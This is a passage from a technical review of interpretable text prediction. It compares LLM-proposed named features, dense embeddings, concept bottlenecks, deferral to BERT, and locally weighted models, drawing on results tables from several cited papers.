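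$$P(\text{mentioned})=\sigma\big(\log(2\cosh\Delta)+\gamma_k\big),\qquad P(\text{first is stronger}\mid\text{mentioned})=\sigma(\Delta+\beta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\gamma_k$ is how readily the language model mentions the feature, and $\beta$ is its bias towards whichever exchange comes first in the prompt. With $\gamma_k=-1$ and $\beta=0$, the language model mentions the feature 53% of the time when $\Delta=1$ and 42% of the time when $\Delta=0$. Not mentioning a feature is thus weak evidence that the two exchanges are alike. The fitted model also shows which scores the comparisons determine reliably, and 16 of the 29 features passed this check.

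GPT-5.4 mini rated every exchange from 0 to 10 on each feature, and a logistic regression with an L1 penalty combined the ratings into predictions. The table gives accuracy on 800 new pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features from earlier research | 3,205 | 63.75 |
| All the named features | 29 | 62.63 |
| Reliable named features only | 16 | 62.13 |
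| Dense embedding | 3,072 | 61.63 |
| Features proposed without any data | 16 | 61.25 |
| Features proposed from a sample of exchanges | 42 | 59.88 |
| Number of words in the reply | 1 | 59.25 |
| Language model choosing directly | none | 56.94 |

The named features were about as accurate as the best methods, and cutting them from 29 to 16 lowered accuracy by only half a point. When the language model scored exchanges by comparing them in pairs, the 16 features were 0.1 points more accurate than all 29. But each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, so the experiment can't rule out a loss of that size.

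The task also leaves little room for a loss of accuracy to appear, since counting words already gives 59.25%, less than five points below the best result. Arnaudo and colleagues didn't fine-tune a language model on the debates, so a more accurate black box may exist. The language model probably didn't benefit much from any memory of these old public threads, since it did poorly when it had to pick the winner directly.

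Arnaudo and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of features, but they average each point over random sets of that size. Their plot therefore shows how a typical set performs, while $A(k)$ describes the best set. Features that a language model proposed without seeing any data did well in small sets, but adding more of them soon stopped improving accuracy, apparently because they overlapped. Sixteen of them varied in only about four independent ways, compared with six to eight for the reliable features.

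### What dense embeddings still add

Another way to measure what named features miss is to add an embedding to them and see how much the predictions improve. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026) reports the figures needed for this comparison on three tasks: predicting whether a Kickstarter project succeeds, whether readers find a book review helpful, and whether a Stack Overflow question is of high quality.

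GPT-5.4 proposed about 90 features at a time, each with a short list of possible values, and a cheaper language model assigned a value to every text. A search then chose up to ten features that most improved the boosted trees' predictions. Next, GPT-5.4 received pairs of texts that the trees had ranked in the wrong order and proposed features to separate them. For example, if the trees had ranked a failed project's vague title above a successful project's specific one, GPT-5.4 might propose a feature for how specific the title's main noun is. On the book reviews, three rounds with this feedback did as well as 15 without it.

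The table gives the AUC when the trees also have ordinary columns, such as a project's funding goal.

| Text inputs | Kickstarter | Book reviews | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
| Ten named features | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| Dense embedding | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| Both | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.961 |

Adding the embedding to the named features raised the AUC by 0.004 on Kickstarter, 0.012 on the book reviews and 0.029 on Stack Overflow. The ten features therefore captured most of the useful information in short project titles but missed more in long questions full of code. Adding word statistics as well raised the AUC on Stack Overflow to 0.970.

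These figures probably understate how much the named features miss. The embeddings came from MiniLM, a small model, and Barlier and Skrlj reduced them to 50 numbers. A larger embedding might have added more. The search also chose its ten features from a pool of more than a thousand, and the paper describes no separate test set, so some of the chosen features may have scored well by chance.

The final predictor isn't transparent either, since it is a set of boosted trees that people can interpret only through SHAP. On Kickstarter, the feature that measures how specific the main noun is had nearly ten times the SHAP importance of any other input, yet all ten features together raised the AUC by only 0.02. High SHAP importance therefore doesn't mean that a feature adds much accuracy.

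### When the concepts are fixed in advance

The features in these experiments could be anything that improved prediction. An insurer may instead require its staff to base decisions on particular concepts, and Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, measured how much this requirement reduces accuracy. Their main task was to decide from a written description of a car accident whether the insured driver was liable, not liable or partly liable. An expert chose eight concepts, such as whether the other driver took defensive action, and annotators marked sentences that expressed them.

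For each concept, the model averages the embeddings of the marked sentences to get a prototype. It compares every sentence of a new description with each prototype and keeps the highest similarity per concept. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the verdict. The expert also fixed the sign of every weight, so evidence that the insured driver was at fault can never count against liability.

Kenny and Shah report an average loss of 7.34 percentage points on this task and a set of beer reviews, and they attribute the loss to the required concepts. Their results table suggests that other design choices caused most of it. In the rows below, "separately" means that BERT processed each sentence on its own. Concept accuracy is how often the prototype most similar to a marked sentence was the right one. All figures are percentages.

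| Model | Accidents: verdict | Accidents: concepts | Beer: verdict | Beer: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 68.68 | – | 84.16 | – |
| Free prototypes, sentences in context | 69.01 | 12.27 | 83.72 | 15.11 |
| Free prototypes, sentences separately | 63.29 | 7.27 | 80.07 | 8.75 |
| Required concepts, sentences in context | 66.28 | 19.77 | 81.40 | 18.81 |
| Required concepts, sentences separately | 60.75 | 45.90 | 77.41 | 44.32 |

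With free prototypes, which did not have to match human concepts, accuracy hardly changed as long as BERT processed the sentences in context. Processing each sentence separately brought accuracy 4.7 points below the black box on average, and requiring the expert's concepts lowered it by another 2.6 points. On the beer reviews, however, a version that required the concepts but combined each sentence's words differently reached 85.05%, better than the black box. According to the paper's text, that result came from a model without required concepts, but the table shows that it came from a model with them.

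Processing sentences separately made the model much better at recognising the concepts. The versions that kept the context were more accurate, but their prototypes matched the named concepts less than half as often. Much of the accuracy they preserved therefore came with a loss of meaningful concepts.

Kenny and Shah also had eight professional claims adjusters classify eight accident descriptions each, half of them with the model's verdict and its most important sentence highlighted. The adjusters took 110 seconds on average with this help and 123 seconds without it. The difference is smaller than the standard error of either average, so it could easily be chance. Kenny and Shah also report a statistically significant difference between the five adjusters who became faster with the model and the three who became slower, but they had grouped the adjusters by that same outcome.

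The adjusters made only one mistake in all, so the study couldn't have shown an improvement in accuracy. It also didn't test help from a black-box model, so it can't show that transparency itself makes a difference to users.

### Passing difficult texts to a black box

Using the readable model only where it is confident can reduce the loss in accuracy. Singh and colleagues set a threshold on the probability that their phrase table gives its top class, and passed every text below the threshold to fine-tuned BERT. When the table classified half of the texts, average accuracy was only 0.0053 lower than with BERT alone.

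If the table keeps a share $c$ of the texts, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=c\,(a_{\text{BERT}}-a_{\text{table}})$$

where both accuracies are for the texts that the table keeps. With $c=0.5$, a loss of 0.0053 means that the table was about one percentage point less accurate than BERT on those texts. Across all texts it was about five points less accurate, so keeping a random half would have cost about 2.6 points. The table's confidence was therefore a good guide to which texts it could handle.

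The other half of the predictions have no transparent explanation, and these are for the difficult texts, where people may most want one. The threshold also doesn't catch confident mistakes, such as those caused by a large positive weight for "Spielberg".

### Weights that change with each case

A readable model can also keep its simple form but use different weights for each case. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* does this for tables of data. To predict a new car's fuel economy, it first gets a prediction from the black-box teacher. It then fits a linear model in which the weight of each training car $j$ is proportional to

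$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat\phi(x_j)-\hat\phi(x^*))^2}{\hat\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the teacher's prediction, $x^*$ is the new car and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the teacher's predictions. Cars with similar predicted fuel economy count most. The fit also includes the new car itself, with the teacher's prediction in place of its unknown fuel economy.

The squared error was 10.81 for a single linear model, 5.25 for the teacher and 5.59 for the local models, so the local models achieved 94% of the teacher's improvement over the linear model. The median over the 17 datasets was also 94%, and the local models' R² was typically 0.006 below the teacher's.

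The reader can recompute each prediction from its weights, but one set of weights no longer covers all cars. The teacher also has to run for every new car, and part of its prediction enters the local model without being explained. If the teacher's predictions follow a bell curve, the weighted average prediction for the training cars is already two thirds of the way from the overall average to the teacher's prediction for the new car. A local model could therefore come fairly close to the teacher without using any of the car's features.

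The choice of features can be unstable too. When the researchers predicted the activity of one gene from 17,322 others, the median local model used 94 genes. When they added small random disturbances to the fit, typically only 15 genes stayed in the model more than 90% of the time. The method reports how often each feature stays in the model, so readers can see which ones are unreliable.

LICEM, the method of De Santis and colleagues, applies a similar idea to concepts in text. A neural network chooses the weights and the intercept for each text $x$:

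$$\text{score}=\sum_j w_j(x)\,c_j+b(x)$$

where $c_j$ is the score of concept $j$. In a drug review, a score of 0.8 for "side effects" with a weight of −1.8 contributes −1.44. If the reviewer adds that most other medicines have the same side effects, the network can choose a weight closer to zero. An ordinary bottleneck has to use the same weight in both cases.

This flexibility greatly improves accuracy when the concepts are inadequate. On CLINC-OOS, which sorts requests to a digital assistant into 151 classes, a plain linear bottleneck reached 12.4% accuracy, LICEM 76.9%, and the small network on embeddings 85.1%. Boosted trees on the same concepts reached only 14.9%, so most of LICEM's accuracy there must come from the network that chooses the weights.

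The explanation doesn't show how that network computes the weights. If "side effects" has a score of 0.8 and the network has already computed a total of 2, it can set the weight to 2.5 to match. The sum is correct, but the reasons for the verdict are in that hidden computation. De Santis and colleagues show that correcting concept scores improves LICEM's predictions, so the concepts do have an effect. But two reviews with identical concept scores can still get opposite verdicts, and the weights don't show which words made the difference.

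### Adding a side channel

A side channel passes unnamed information to the final step alongside the named concepts. Concept embedding models, for example, give each concept a vector as well as a score, and the final layer uses all the vectors. On CLINC-OOS, such a model reached 76.4%, about the same as LICEM. A reader can understand a score of 0.7 for "side effects", but not the individual numbers in the accompanying vector.

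A simpler design keeps the named and unnamed inputs apart:

$$\text{score}=\underbrace{\sum_j w_j c_j}_{\text{named}}+\underbrace{v^\top r}_{\text{unnamed}}$$

where $r$ contains the unnamed inputs and $v$ their weights. If the named part of a film review's score is −0.3 and the unnamed part is +0.8, the model classifies the review as favourable even though every reason it can give, taken together, points the other way.

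The division between the named and unnamed parts is somewhat arbitrary because the embedding also contains information about the named concepts. The fit can therefore shift weight from a concept such as "slow plot" to unnamed coordinates without changing the predictions much. Fitting the named part first, and then fitting the unnamed part only to the remaining errors, prevents this. Researchers can then count how often the unnamed part reverses the prediction and have a person check those cases.
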